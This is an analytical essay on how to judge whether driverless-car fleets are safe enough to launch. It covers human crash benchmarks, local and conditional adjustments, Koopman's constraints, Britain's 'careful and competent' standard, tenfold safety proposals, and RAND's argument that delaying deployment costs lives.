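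The correction for unreported crashes is very uncertain when the crashes are minor. A second estimate, from volunteers whose cars carried recording equipment, is that police hear of only 16% of damage-only crashes. The human benchmark for all crashes is 8.9 per million miles with the first estimate and 19.8 with the second. A fleet with 12 crashes per million miles would therefore have a third more crashes than human drivers under the first estimate and 39% fewer under the second. A startup's claim to have fewer crashes than human drivers means very little unless the startup also says which correction it used.

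Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend comparing more serious outcomes, such as airbag deployments and serious injuries. They advise against using tows, since an operator may tow a driverless car for only a damaged sensor. Jang's data support this, as only the driverless car needed a tow in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle did in 159.

Teoh and colleagues addressed the reporting problem by removing trivial crashes from the driverless total, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read companies' accounts of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%. This method avoids guessing how many crashes human drivers don't report, but it relies on the researchers' judgement and on accounts that the companies wrote and partly redacted.

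The finished benchmarks differ greatly between places.

| Human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets, 2022 | United States | Maricopa County (Phoenix) | San Francisco | Los Angeles County |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In injury crashes, per million miles (corrected for underreporting) | 1.76 | 1.81 | 5.82 | 2.26 |
| In fatal crashes, per billion miles | 18.0 | 24.2 | 39.5 | 23.5 |

Local benchmarks give a fairer comparison but are less precise. San Francisco's fatal crash rate is based on only 34 vehicles, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 55 per billion miles. The human benchmark is uncertain too, and one year of data from one city may not be enough to estimate it.

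### The same streets at the same hours

Waymo (2026) found an even wider range across the 50 largest US urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. The national average overstated Boston's rate by a factor of about three and understated Memphis's by about the same factor.

This example has one startup in each city and assumes, for simplicity, that everyone knows each startup's true rate. The national figure below is the 18 per billion miles from the previous table, and the local figures are a third of that and three times that.

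| Vehicles in fatal crashes, per billion miles | Boston startup | Memphis startup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its cars | 9 | 27 |
| Human drivers nationally | 18 | 18 |
| Human drivers on the same streets | 6 | 54 |
| Result against the national average | 50% lower: passes | 50% higher: fails |
| Result against local drivers | 50% higher: fails | 50% lower: passes |

The Boston startup could truthfully advertise half the national rate while making Boston's streets more dangerous. The Memphis startup would look reckless even though it was preventing half of the fatal crashes its cars would otherwise have been in. Because a company chooses where its cars operate, it can look safer against a national benchmark by choosing an easy city.

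The same mistake is possible within a city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, found that fatal crash rates were 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as on weekdays in daytime. A fair benchmark gives each kind of driving the weight it has in the fleet's own miles:

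B = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

where w is the share of the fleet's miles driven in certain conditions and h is the human crash rate in those conditions. Set the weekday daytime rate at 1. A fleet that drives 80% of its miles then and 20% on weekend nights has a benchmark of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6.2 = 2.04. That is twice the benchmark for a fleet that drives only on weekdays in daytime. *Dynamic benchmarks* applies this kind of adjustment to Waymo's miles, because matching by county alone misses where and when the cars drive.

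Safety comparisons that ignore road type have been misleading before. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined a claim that cars with more automation crashed 43% less often than cars with less. Adjusting for how much of the driving was on freeways reduced the difference to 10%.

Weather is harder to adjust for. Police record whether a crash happened in the rain, but the public mileage data don't show how many miles people drive in the rain. A startup that suspends service in storms should therefore disclose that the human crash rate it uses for comparison includes driving in storms.

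Because many benchmarks are defensible, a company could try several and publish the most flattering one. Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing the benchmark before the fleet has driven many miles, so that critics can dispute it before anyone knows which choice favours the company.

### Koopman's school crossings

Even a perfect benchmark yields only a single total. To test whether a total is enough, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless tomorrow and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, everyone killed is a child in a marked school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light.

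This world easily achieves a positive risk balance, with 75% fewer deaths than with human drivers. Koopman still expects the public to reject it, and "for good reason". Human drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians of all ages in 2022, so children on foot would be in much more danger than they are now. The total number of deaths doesn't show who dies or whether the car was driving recklessly.

A defender of counting net lives saved could answer that nobody would have to accept those deaths. If they all happened the same way, engineers would know what to fix, and the company could keep the cars away from schools until the engineers had fixed it. That is a good practical answer, but it requires the company to look at more than the total, which on its own would have looked like a great success.

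Suppose instead that no fix is possible and the only alternative is to bring back human drivers. The defender can then say that doing so would kill 30,000 more people a year, some of them children. The driverless world also loses fewer years of life. If each child killed loses 70 years and today's victims lose 35 on average, it loses 700,000 years annually, compared with 1.4 million at present. Angry headlines show what the public would tolerate, but not which world is better.

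If those really are the only two options, this reply is hard to dismiss. The remaining objection is that children would bear more risk so that everyone else could bear less. Whether that can be fair to people who never agreed to it is a separate question, but the German commission would probably have sided with Koopman. When it discussed how to program cars for unavoidable crashes, it accepted minimising the number of victims if this reduced the risk to every road user equally, and compared this to vaccination. Koopman's scenario doesn't meet that condition, because the risk to children goes up.

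Koopman concludes that positive risk balance should be one of several requirements, and that a very good result on one cannot make up for failing another. The thought experiment is deliberately extreme, but a startup would have difficulty noticing a milder version. To be 95% confident that its cars kill pedestrians no more often than human drivers did in 2022, they would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. The startup can't wait for enough deaths to detect the pattern, so it has to look for warning signs, such as speeding near schools or passing stopped school buses, and treat them as safety failures even when nobody is hurt.

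### Being safer and knowing it

Whether a fleet achieves a positive risk balance depends on its true rate of harm, which nobody can observe directly. A fleet can therefore meet or fail this condition long before anyone can tell from its record. The German commission did not settle how much safer the cars should be or which methods would give reliable confidence that they are safer.

Its rule requires only that licensing "promises" less harm. The Open Road Law Blog argued that the condition should perhaps be "actual, verifiable gains" instead. This choice matters more to a startup than almost any detail of the benchmark, because a startup can make a promise before launch, but most of the miles that could verify a gain come afterwards.

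It can take just as long to show that a fleet falls short of this threshold. Scanlon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a fleet 25% *more* dangerous than human drivers would need to drive about 76 million miles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result on injury crashes. At 5 million miles a year, the startup could fall short for 15 years before its injury record was likely to show it.

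A company could launch without statistical proof if it expects to reduce harm, but believing that its cars are probably safer isn't enough. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that they cause half as much harm as human drivers and a 40% chance that they cause twice as much. The expected harm is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 times the human level, so launching would increase expected harm. In this example, the company has to be more than two-thirds sure that its cars are the safer kind before launching reduces expected harm. That threshold is much lower than 95%, but it rises if the bad case is worse. If the cars might be five times as dangerous as human drivers instead of twice, the company has to be about 89% sure.

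## Stricter and different thresholds

The average driver is a low standard for a machine that never drinks or gets tired. Some stricter thresholds compare the cars with a better driver or require them to be several times safer than the average driver, while others don't use a crash rate.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write safety principles. These must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the cars. Careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

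The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that the safety standard is higher than that of the average driver, partly because some people can drive well but don't always make the effort.

The document doesn't estimate how much safer a careful and competent driver is than average, but US figures give a rough idea. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023) lists the shares of 2019 road deaths that involved alcohol (28%), speed (26%), distraction (9%) and drowsiness (2%). Some deaths involved more than one of these factors, so between 35% and 72% involved none. If careless driving made up only a small part of all miles, a careful driver would be 1.4 to 2.9 times as safe as the average driver. The upper end is probably too high, because people speed over many miles.

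A startup would meet the British standard mainly by showing good driving behaviour. The draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the operating domain. Under them, companies should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Officials could check much of this before launch, using simulation, test tracks and road trials. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for self-driving cars. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding standard, modelled on a human driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

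The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that British trials would be too small to show whether a company had met it. It also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent" because nobody had defined one, it would go beyond international rules, and the department expected it to delay cars that would make the roads safer. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it.

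The department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will also crash as rarely, and this may be wrong. When a person passes a driving test, the examiner can assume they will use ordinary human eyesight and common sense in situations the test didn't cover. A self-driving car's good performance is weaker evidence of how it will handle untested situations. If its software fails to recognise a pedestrian once in a million miles, an examiner is unlikely to see it happen.

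The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027. A company will also need the consent of London's transport authority to carry passengers in the city. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee reported in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that its members were unconvinced that safety results from US cities would carry over to London's complex roads. The draft principles also require comparisons with human drivers to use comparable places and circumstances. A startup with a good record in Phoenix would have to explain why that record is relevant to London.

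### Geistfeld's factor of two

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed a threshold in 2017 for deciding when a company is liable for a crash that its software caused while working as intended. Geistfeld argues that a company has met its legal duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing before launch shows that its fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The company would still have to warn customers about the remaining risk and would remain liable for faulty hardware and programming errors.

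A single system drives every car in the fleet, so Geistfeld would judge it by the fleet's record instead of the circumstances of each crash. This would also make liability easier to predict. Pankey (2023) explains in *Where Tech Meets Tort* that US states use different tests for a defective design. Most weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, but some still consider whether the product is as safe as consumers expect. Geistfeld believes the resulting uncertainty slows development, and wants NHTSA to set one federal standard for testing before launch.

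That standard would have to specify how many miles are enough. Under the zero-failure formula, the startup with 100 cars would have to drive 7.8 million miles without an injury to be 95% confident that its injury rate is at most half the human rate. Driving that far would take about 19 months. A fleet exactly twice as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, and it would need to be almost nine times as safe to have a 50% chance. The same test for deaths would take 550 million miles. The startup could collect little of this evidence while safety drivers were on board.

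Another objection to relying on the fleet's record is legal. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that courts decide fault on the facts of a particular case. A person who has driven perfectly for 40 years is still at fault after running a red light while drunk. Koopman and Widen argue that a company whose car runs a red light and kills someone should not escape liability on the grounds that its fleet has halved the death rate.

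Geistfeld's approach seems reasonable for crashes that no practical change to the software would have prevented. It is much less convincing for a car that runs red lights, because engineers can find and fix that fault. Pankey supported the proposal but doubted that NHTSA would adopt anything so sweeping soon. A startup therefore shouldn't count on its fleet average as a legal defence.

### Ten times safer

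Families for Safe Streets is an organisation of people who were injured or lost relatives in crashes. Its paper *Safety First, Always* would require a company to show at least a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes compared with human drivers before full-scale commercial deployment. The cars would also have to be no worse than human drivers in any single operating domain.

Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) gives the organisation's reason, comparing the human benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. This is a fair criticism of a standard that only requires equality, but it doesn't explain why the factor should be ten, since a seat belt that halved deaths would still be worth wearing.

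Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework, argues in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) that the tenfold standard is achievable because Waymo has already reached it. The figures he cites only partly support this. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, or about 17 times as safe by that measure. But it reports only 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity, which is between five and six times as safe and falls short of the tenfold standard.

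Under the framework, less proven systems could run supervised pilots at lower thresholds, such as two or four times safer. The requirement for each operating domain is harder to meet. If the startup divided its driving equally among ten domains, each would get 500,000 miles a year, and the startup would need almost eight years without an injury to be 95% confident that it matched human drivers in each. Changing Lanes suggests judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations instead of deaths, with minimum sample sizes agreed in advance. This would help, but a small fleet would still have to rely mostly on crashes and violations.

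### A margin for error

Koopman has a different reason for a factor of ten. The cars' true death rate may only need to match that of human drivers, but before launch the company has just an estimate of it, which could be badly wrong.

Call the human death rate h and the company's estimate for its cars e. If the true rate could be up to k times the estimate, the company can be confident of at least matching human drivers only if

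k × e ≤ h, so e ≤ h / k

If a company's estimate of its cars' death rate may be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate must be no more than a tenth of the rate for human drivers. At the 2024 US rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 0.119, or one death per 840 million miles.

The table shows what smaller and larger margins achieve, assuming that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, that the true rate has a 5% chance of being more than ten times the estimate, and that the logarithm of the error is normally distributed.

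| The company estimates that its cars are | Chance that they are really more dangerous than human drivers | Expected deaths per mile, compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| as safe as human drivers | 50% | 2.7 times as many |
| 2 times safer | 31% | 1.3 times as many |
| 5 times safer | 13% | about half |
| 10 times safer | 5% | about a quarter |
| 100 times safer | 0.05% | about a fortieth |

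Even a company that estimates its cars are twice as safe as human drivers would increase expected deaths by launching, because underestimating the death rate tenfold adds far more deaths than overestimating it tenfold prevents. Under these assumptions, launching leaves expected deaths unchanged when the company estimates its cars are about 2.7 times safer. If its estimates also tend to be optimistic by a factor of three, cars it estimates to be ten times safer still have roughly a 20% chance of being more dangerous than human drivers.

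Koopman has argued for a second factor of ten, which makes 100 in all. According to a student's notes of the 2023 talk, the first factor covers uncertainty about how well the cars will perform, and the second covers changes in who bears the risk. If a company designs its cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers and they turn out to be only ten times safer, pedestrians could bear ten times their usual share of the risk without being worse off. Koopman means the factor of 100 as a design target, so the company does not have to prove that it achieved it.

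Proving the target by driving would be impractical, because showing with 95% confidence that its cars were ten times safer would require the company to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death. It has to use other means to defend both its estimate and the claim that the estimate is wrong by no more than a factor of ten. A company under pressure could reach any target on paper by making its estimate more optimistic. A useful check would be to forecast the crash rate of each new software version and compare it with the actual rate. If past forecasts of minor crashes were often wrong by a factor of five, a tenfold margin for deaths is probably too small.

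### Unreasonable risk

Automotive safety standards often require the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that any remaining risk is acceptable by society's standards. According to Koopman and Widen, the factors US regulators consider when they apply this requirement include how useful the product is, how many people are exposed, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible.

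A startup can work on this before it has crash data by identifying hazards, reducing them, testing the results and setting out the evidence in a safety case. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers will need audited safety management systems, credible simulation tools and continuous monitoring after launch. The cars must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver, a threshold close to Britain's.

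Britain traditionally requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Koopman summarizes this as a duty to reduce each identified risk unless the cost is extreme. This standard can require improvements even after a car is safer than human drivers, but it still depends on how dangerous the car is.

For example, suppose safety drivers would cost the startup $10 million a year and prevent half of the injuries its cars would cause without them. If the cars alone would injure people at the same rate as human drivers, the safety drivers prevent about two injuries a year, at $5 million each. The company could argue that this cost is disproportionate. If the cars are ten times as dangerous, the safety drivers prevent about 19 injuries a year for the same money, and the argument for removing them is much weaker. A startup that doesn't know its injury rate can't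 tell which case applies.

### A fleet of 18-year-olds

Regulators usually apply both of these thresholds to specific hazards. NHTSA's recalls, for example, address identifiable defects, such as an airbag that doesn't open. Koopman points out that a car can have a higher crash rate than every other model without being recalled, if nobody can find a specific cause.

Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. The software has quick reactions but misses subtle signs of danger and gets into situations that an experienced driver would avoid. It has no specific fault for engineers to fix. The "absence of unreasonable risk" standard, as regulators apply it, would allow this fleet even though the cars might make the city's roads much more dangerous.

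Self-driving cars that are only as safe as 18-year-old drivers could pose a larger risk than those drivers, whom society already accepts. The drivers make up a small part of traffic and get better with age, while nothing guarantees that the software will improve. Suppose 18-year-olds crash three times as often as the average driver. If self-driving cars with that crash rate replaced 5% of the city's driving, crashes would rise by 10%, and they would triple if the cars replaced all of it.

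A better defence is that poor judgement is itself a hazard. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, so a company that took the standard seriously should investigate why its cars keep getting into dangerous situations. In principle, the definition could therefore exclude this fleet. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that a manufacturer could use the threshold as an overall design goal, but they say banning a whole vehicle for its crash rate would be a dramatic change for regulators.

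The example also raises a problem for Britain's approach. A licensed 18-year-old has recently demonstrated careful and competent driving to an examiner. If the assessment for self-driving cars resembles a driving test, a fleet that drives like novices might pass it.

Requiring a positive risk balance would exclude the 18-year-old fleet, at least once enough crashes had happened to reveal the problem, but it would allow the fleet in Koopman's school-crossing example. Requiring the absence of unreasonable risk would exclude Koopman's fleet, because running red lights is an obvious defect. Each threshold excludes a fleet that the other would allow, which is a good reason to require both.

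### Koopman's list of constraints

Koopman goes further and proposes eight constraints, all of which a company must meet. The approach comes from Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means setting a minimum for each requirement and accepting any option that meets them all. Koopman prefers this to a single weighted score because such a score lets a gain for one group cancel out harm to another. The last column below is a rough judgement of what a startup could show before it removes the safety driver.

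| Constraint | What it requires | Evidence before driverless operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive risk balance | No more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles | Estimates only |
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver | Good, from simulation and tracks |
| No risk transfer | No substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group | Weak |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect that would justify a recall | Good for known hazards |
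| Road rules | Obeys them unless there is a good reason not to | Good |
| No negligence | No behaviour that could cost a person their licence | Fairly good |
| Industry standards | Follows the relevant safety and security standards | Good, from an audit |
| Net transport risk | Does not make travel as a whole more dangerous | Almost none |

A startup could meet four or five of these thresholds even if its cars have driven too few miles to estimate a death rate. US law doesn't require carmakers to follow the industry's own safety standards, so agreeing to an outside audit would distinguish a careful company from one that only promises to be careful.

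The objection is that every added constraint can delay a system that would reduce deaths. Suppose such a system has a 90% chance of passing each of eight tests. If the results are independent, it has only a 43% chance of passing them all (0.9⁸). In practice the chance would be higher, because a well-designed car tends to do well on several tests. But each added test gives a good system another way to fail, and people may die while the company tries again.

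Koopman partly accepts this drawback, writing that the public may first accept systems that save somewhat fewer lives but meet the other constraints. Koopman also opposes waiting for perfection, and would let the company launch once its cars meet every minimum.

The constraints differ in how much delay they cause. Checking that a car stops for school buses takes little time, and engineers can learn from a failure what to fix. Net transport risk is much harder to justify as a condition of launch, because it depends on how millions of people choose to travel. A reader replying to Koopman noted that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways would also reduce crashes, but society probably wouldn't accept it.

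The delay also depends on how much proof a regulator requires. The startup would need about 260 years to prove statistically that its cars kill pedestrians no more often than human drivers do. If the regulator instead requires it to test how its cars respond to pedestrians and fix every dangerous pattern it finds, the delay might be months.

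## The argument that waiting costs lives

While a company gathers evidence, human drivers keep having fatal crashes. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, about 100 a day, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Some supporters of driverless cars conclude that delaying them leads to more deaths, as John Stossel does in his Reason column *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026).

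The argument has five steps:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people.
2. The automated driving system is safer than they are, or soon will be.
3. Driving on public roads makes the system improve faster.
4. If the launch is late, wide adoption will be late too.
5. Launching early therefore saves lives.

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) applies the same reasoning to research on the ethics of these cars. If the research slows automation, people die in the meantime. The paper calls this perhaps the strongest argument against doing such research at all. Its main replies are that the safety benefit was still speculative and that making one group safer may harm another.

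### Musk's version

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, used the argument to defend Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), he wrote that Autopilot, when used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, and that it would therefore be "morally reprehensible" to hold it back just to avoid critical news coverage or legal liability. In 2017 Consumer Reports quoted him as saying that it would be "morally wrong to withhold functionalities that improve safety" for such reasons.

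Musk's claim is narrower than it sounds. He was talking about features that improve safety, and Autopilot relied on a human to supervise it. He condemned fear of criticism and lawsuits as motives for holding such features back. A company that holds a system back because it can't tell whether the system improves safety has a much better reason.

In 2016, Tesla didn't have enough data to be confident that Autopilot was safer than the average driver. Musk pointed out that Americans had one road death per 89 million miles and that Autopilot would soon have driven twice that distance. One person had died with Autopilot engaged. A system as deadly as the average driver would average two deaths over 178 million miles, and would have one or none about 41% of the time. Autopilot may have been safer, but this record was weak evidence for it.

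### The RAND model

Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by waiting. In the model they describe in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the user supplies guesses about how quickly driverless cars will spread and improve, and the model calculates how many people would die each year with and without the cars.

The inputs include how much people would drive if driverless cars never arrived, and how the safety of ordinary cars would change. The user also chooses when driverless cars go on sale, how widely they spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones. Leaving out the extra travel, the core of the calculation is

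lives saved in a year = D × s × g

where D is the number of deaths expected without driverless cars, s is the share of all miles they drive, and g is how much safer they are than human drivers, as a fraction.

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars on the market when they are 10%, 75%, or 90% safer than the average human driver. They modeled 500 possible futures and found that an earlier launch saved more lives in the near term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. In many cases the difference was more than half a million lives. Waiting did about as well only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

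In one early-launch scenario from RAND, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of US miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are already 90% safer, buyers adopt them faster. The cars then reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

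RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a startup developing autonomous vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND stated that neither he nor those companies influenced the report, which was peer reviewed. The report's arithmetic is easy to check, so the family connection matters mostly when judging its choice of assumptions.

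The researchers' conclusion was also more moderate than their headline numbers. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the full report as saying that launching cars just slightly safer than the average human driver "may be too permissive", given what society expects of machines. The report suggested that a middle ground might save the most lives.

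### Where the million lives come from

A cruder version of the model shows which assumptions matter. It assumes that 37,000 people would die each year without driverless cars, and that both the cars' share of miles and their safety rise in a straight line between RAND's dates. Launching early saves about 780,000 lives by 2070, and launching late saves about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but the ratio between them is almost the same. The other rows of the table use different assumptions.

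| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
| --- | --- |
| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer; 90% safer by 2035 | 780,000 |
| Launch in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Launch in 2020 at *twice* the human death rate; 90% safer by 2035 | 750,000 |
| Launch in 2020 at *five times* the human death rate; 90% safer by 2035 | 660,000 |
| Launch in 2020 at 10% safer; no improvement afterwards | 90,000 |
| Launch in 2035 at 90% safer, having improved just as fast in testing | 530,000 |

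Only about 7% of the lives in the first row are saved before 2035, while few people have driverless cars, so safety at launch has little effect on the total. Launching cars that are at first five times as deadly as human drivers still saves many more lives overall than waiting, despite causing about 74,000 extra deaths in the first 12 years.

That calculation is not a good reason to launch such cars, because it depends on the assumptions that they become excellent by 2035 and that people keep switching to them while they are killing tens of thousands. If the cars never improve, waiting for better ones saves more than four times as many lives.

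The last row separates the effect of later adoption from the effect of slower improvement. Even if testing improves the cars as fast as public use would, waiting until 2035 leads to about 240,000 more deaths because people start switching 15 years later. The case for an early launch could therefore hold even if engineers learned nothing from driverless miles, but only if the delay postponed adoption across the country.

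RAND's model also assumes that the cars' safety at launch is known. It compares launching cars that are 10% safer than human drivers with launching cars that are 90% safer. Kalra recognised this gap and asked how anyone would know that cars had reached a given level of safety before they were in wide use. By the method she and Paddock used, a company would need to drive about 22 billion miles for even a 50% chance of showing that its cars kill 10% fewer people than human drivers do. At 5 million miles a year, that would take the startup more than 4,000 years.

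So the model is a strong argument against a regulator who insists on near-perfect cars when good ones are available, but it does not describe a company that is unsure whether its cars are safer. To use the model to justify launching, a startup would first have to say which row of the table it is in, which it doesn't know.

### Safer cars, but whose?

Supporters of the argument can now point to a large driverless fleet with a good record, which they lacked in 2017. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) cites Waymo's figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries over more than 220 million miles. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that people compare machines with an idealised version of themselves, and that people die because this double standard slows the adoption of safer cars.

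Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol also organised an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians, asking governments to clear the way for driverless cars. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that the letter relied on a study by Waymo employees that covered 56.7 million miles. No other company publishes comparable data. The doctors see this as a problem and want federal rules requiring every company to report such data. They also ask states to encourage deployment where the data support it, a condition that a startup with no driverless record does not yet meet.

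*AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) presents two opposing comparisons between self-driving cars and drug trials. In a newspaper essay, a neurosurgeon compared Waymo's results to a trial that doctors stop early because the benefit is so large that withholding the treatment would be unethical. A co-writer of a book on driverless cars replied that a drug trial with as many deaths as these road tests would have been halted, and that a drug company can't excuse deaths by saying the patients might have died anyway.

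That reply gets trials wrong. People die during trials of cancer drugs, and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. But the neurosurgeon's comparison doesn't help a startup much, because a successful trial is evidence mainly for the drug that was tested. It may make a similar drug from another company more promising, but doctors would still want to see that drug's own results. Waymo has shown that a good automated driving system is possible. That should raise anyone's estimate of a newcomer's chances, but how much depends on how similar the two systems are.

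Some researchers are more cautious even about Waymo. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said he was "quite confident" that driverless trips would eventually be significantly safer than human-driven ones, but that he lacked the information to judge whether Waymo's cars already were. The phrase "is or soon will be safer" blurs this distinction. If a system will be safer than human drivers next year, the company has a good reason to finish it, but it has a reason to launch today only if launching would help finish the system sooner or bring forward its widespread use.

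Zipper makes two further objections. One, which comes from Koopman, is that extra travel can outweigh a lower crash rate per mile. This matters most for cars that are only slightly safer. An 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit of RAND's 10% safer car, while a car that was 90% safer would still reduce deaths unless travel grew tenfold.

The other objection is that cities and regulators have cheaper ways to save lives, such as automatic speed limiters, protected bike lanes and traffic cameras. This is a good argument about public spending but a weak one against a startup, which doesn't control that spending. It does mean that human driving may get safer without driverless cars. US road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025 and were 4.3% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. Driverless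 cars that were 80% safer than human drivers would have to take over about 8% of all US driving to achieve the 2025 reduction by themselves.

### Whether the cars must drive alone to improve

RAND argued in 2017 that self-driving software improves mainly through driving on different roads and in different places and weather, and that small test fleets with safety drivers gathered this experience slowly. Wider use would therefore make the cars safer sooner. This supports driving more miles, but the cars could drive them with safety drivers on board.

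In January 2026, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Carscoops later reported that customers supervising Tesla's Full Self-Driving system had passed 10.03 billion miles and were adding about 29 million a day. At that rate, they cover the hypothetical startup's yearly 5 million miles in about four hours.

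Tesla's experience also suggests that miles alone are not enough. Carscoops reports that when the company passed Musk's figure, a version that customers could use unsupervised still seemed a long way off. Musk had previously put the requirement at 6 billion miles, according to Electrek. Waymo had carried passengers without a driver in several cities while its driverless total was still in the low hundreds of millions of miles. The two companies differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show what caused their different results, but it is evidence against the idea that the company with the most miles will have the safest cars.

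*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo paper, also found that models that predict traffic and plan a route through it improve with more computing power and data. As the computing budget grows, the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data. The paper also covers training a model on the recorded driving of other road users. A car records the same pedestrians, cyclists and bad drivers whether or not it has a safety driver on board.

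Companies seem able to learn some lessons only by running cars without safety drivers. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Slotkin explains that Waymo's cars treated the dead lights as four-way stops but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Cars stopped and blocked intersections. Nobody was hurt, and the cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections. Safety drivers would probably have driven on, and the company might not have discovered that its remote staff could be overwhelmed.

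Supervised driving also cannot show what the car would have done if the human had not taken over, or how passengers behave when nobody is in charge, such as whether they fasten their seat belts.

A company could learn much of this without removing the safety drivers. It could tell them to intervene only when somebody is in danger, and it could run a drill that floods its remote staff with requests. Henry Liu told Zipper that a human would find the driving routine in about 95% of the situations where driverless cars crash or disengage. If so, many of the remaining faults should show up in supervised driving, where routine situations are common.

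Public use may not bring the largest improvements. Scanlon and colleagues observe that fundamental improvements to a safety technology tend to slow once it is in use. Engineers proposed airbags in the 1950s, General Motors first sold them in the early 1970s, and some early designs endangered certain occupants. Airbags are a limited precedent, because a carmaker can't send better ones to cars it has already sold, whereas a driverless fleet can receive new software overnight. But a company can still become reluctant to redesign a system that passengers already depend on.

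Learning gives a startup little reason to launch now unless it can name specific things it expects to learn in its first few million driverless miles that it could not learn with a safety driver. These might include how often cars get stuck and need remote help, or what happens at pick-up points when nobody on board can talk to the driver of the car behind. The claim that the system will get better with experience is too general.

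### One startup among many

RAND's example is a national policy that holds back every driverless car for 20 years, whereas a startup that waits delays only its own cars. Waymo, Baidu and the British firm Wayve were all testing driverless taxis in London in October 2026 (O'Malley, 2026, *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*). If a fourth company spent another year testing, Londoners would probably still get driverless taxis at about the same time.

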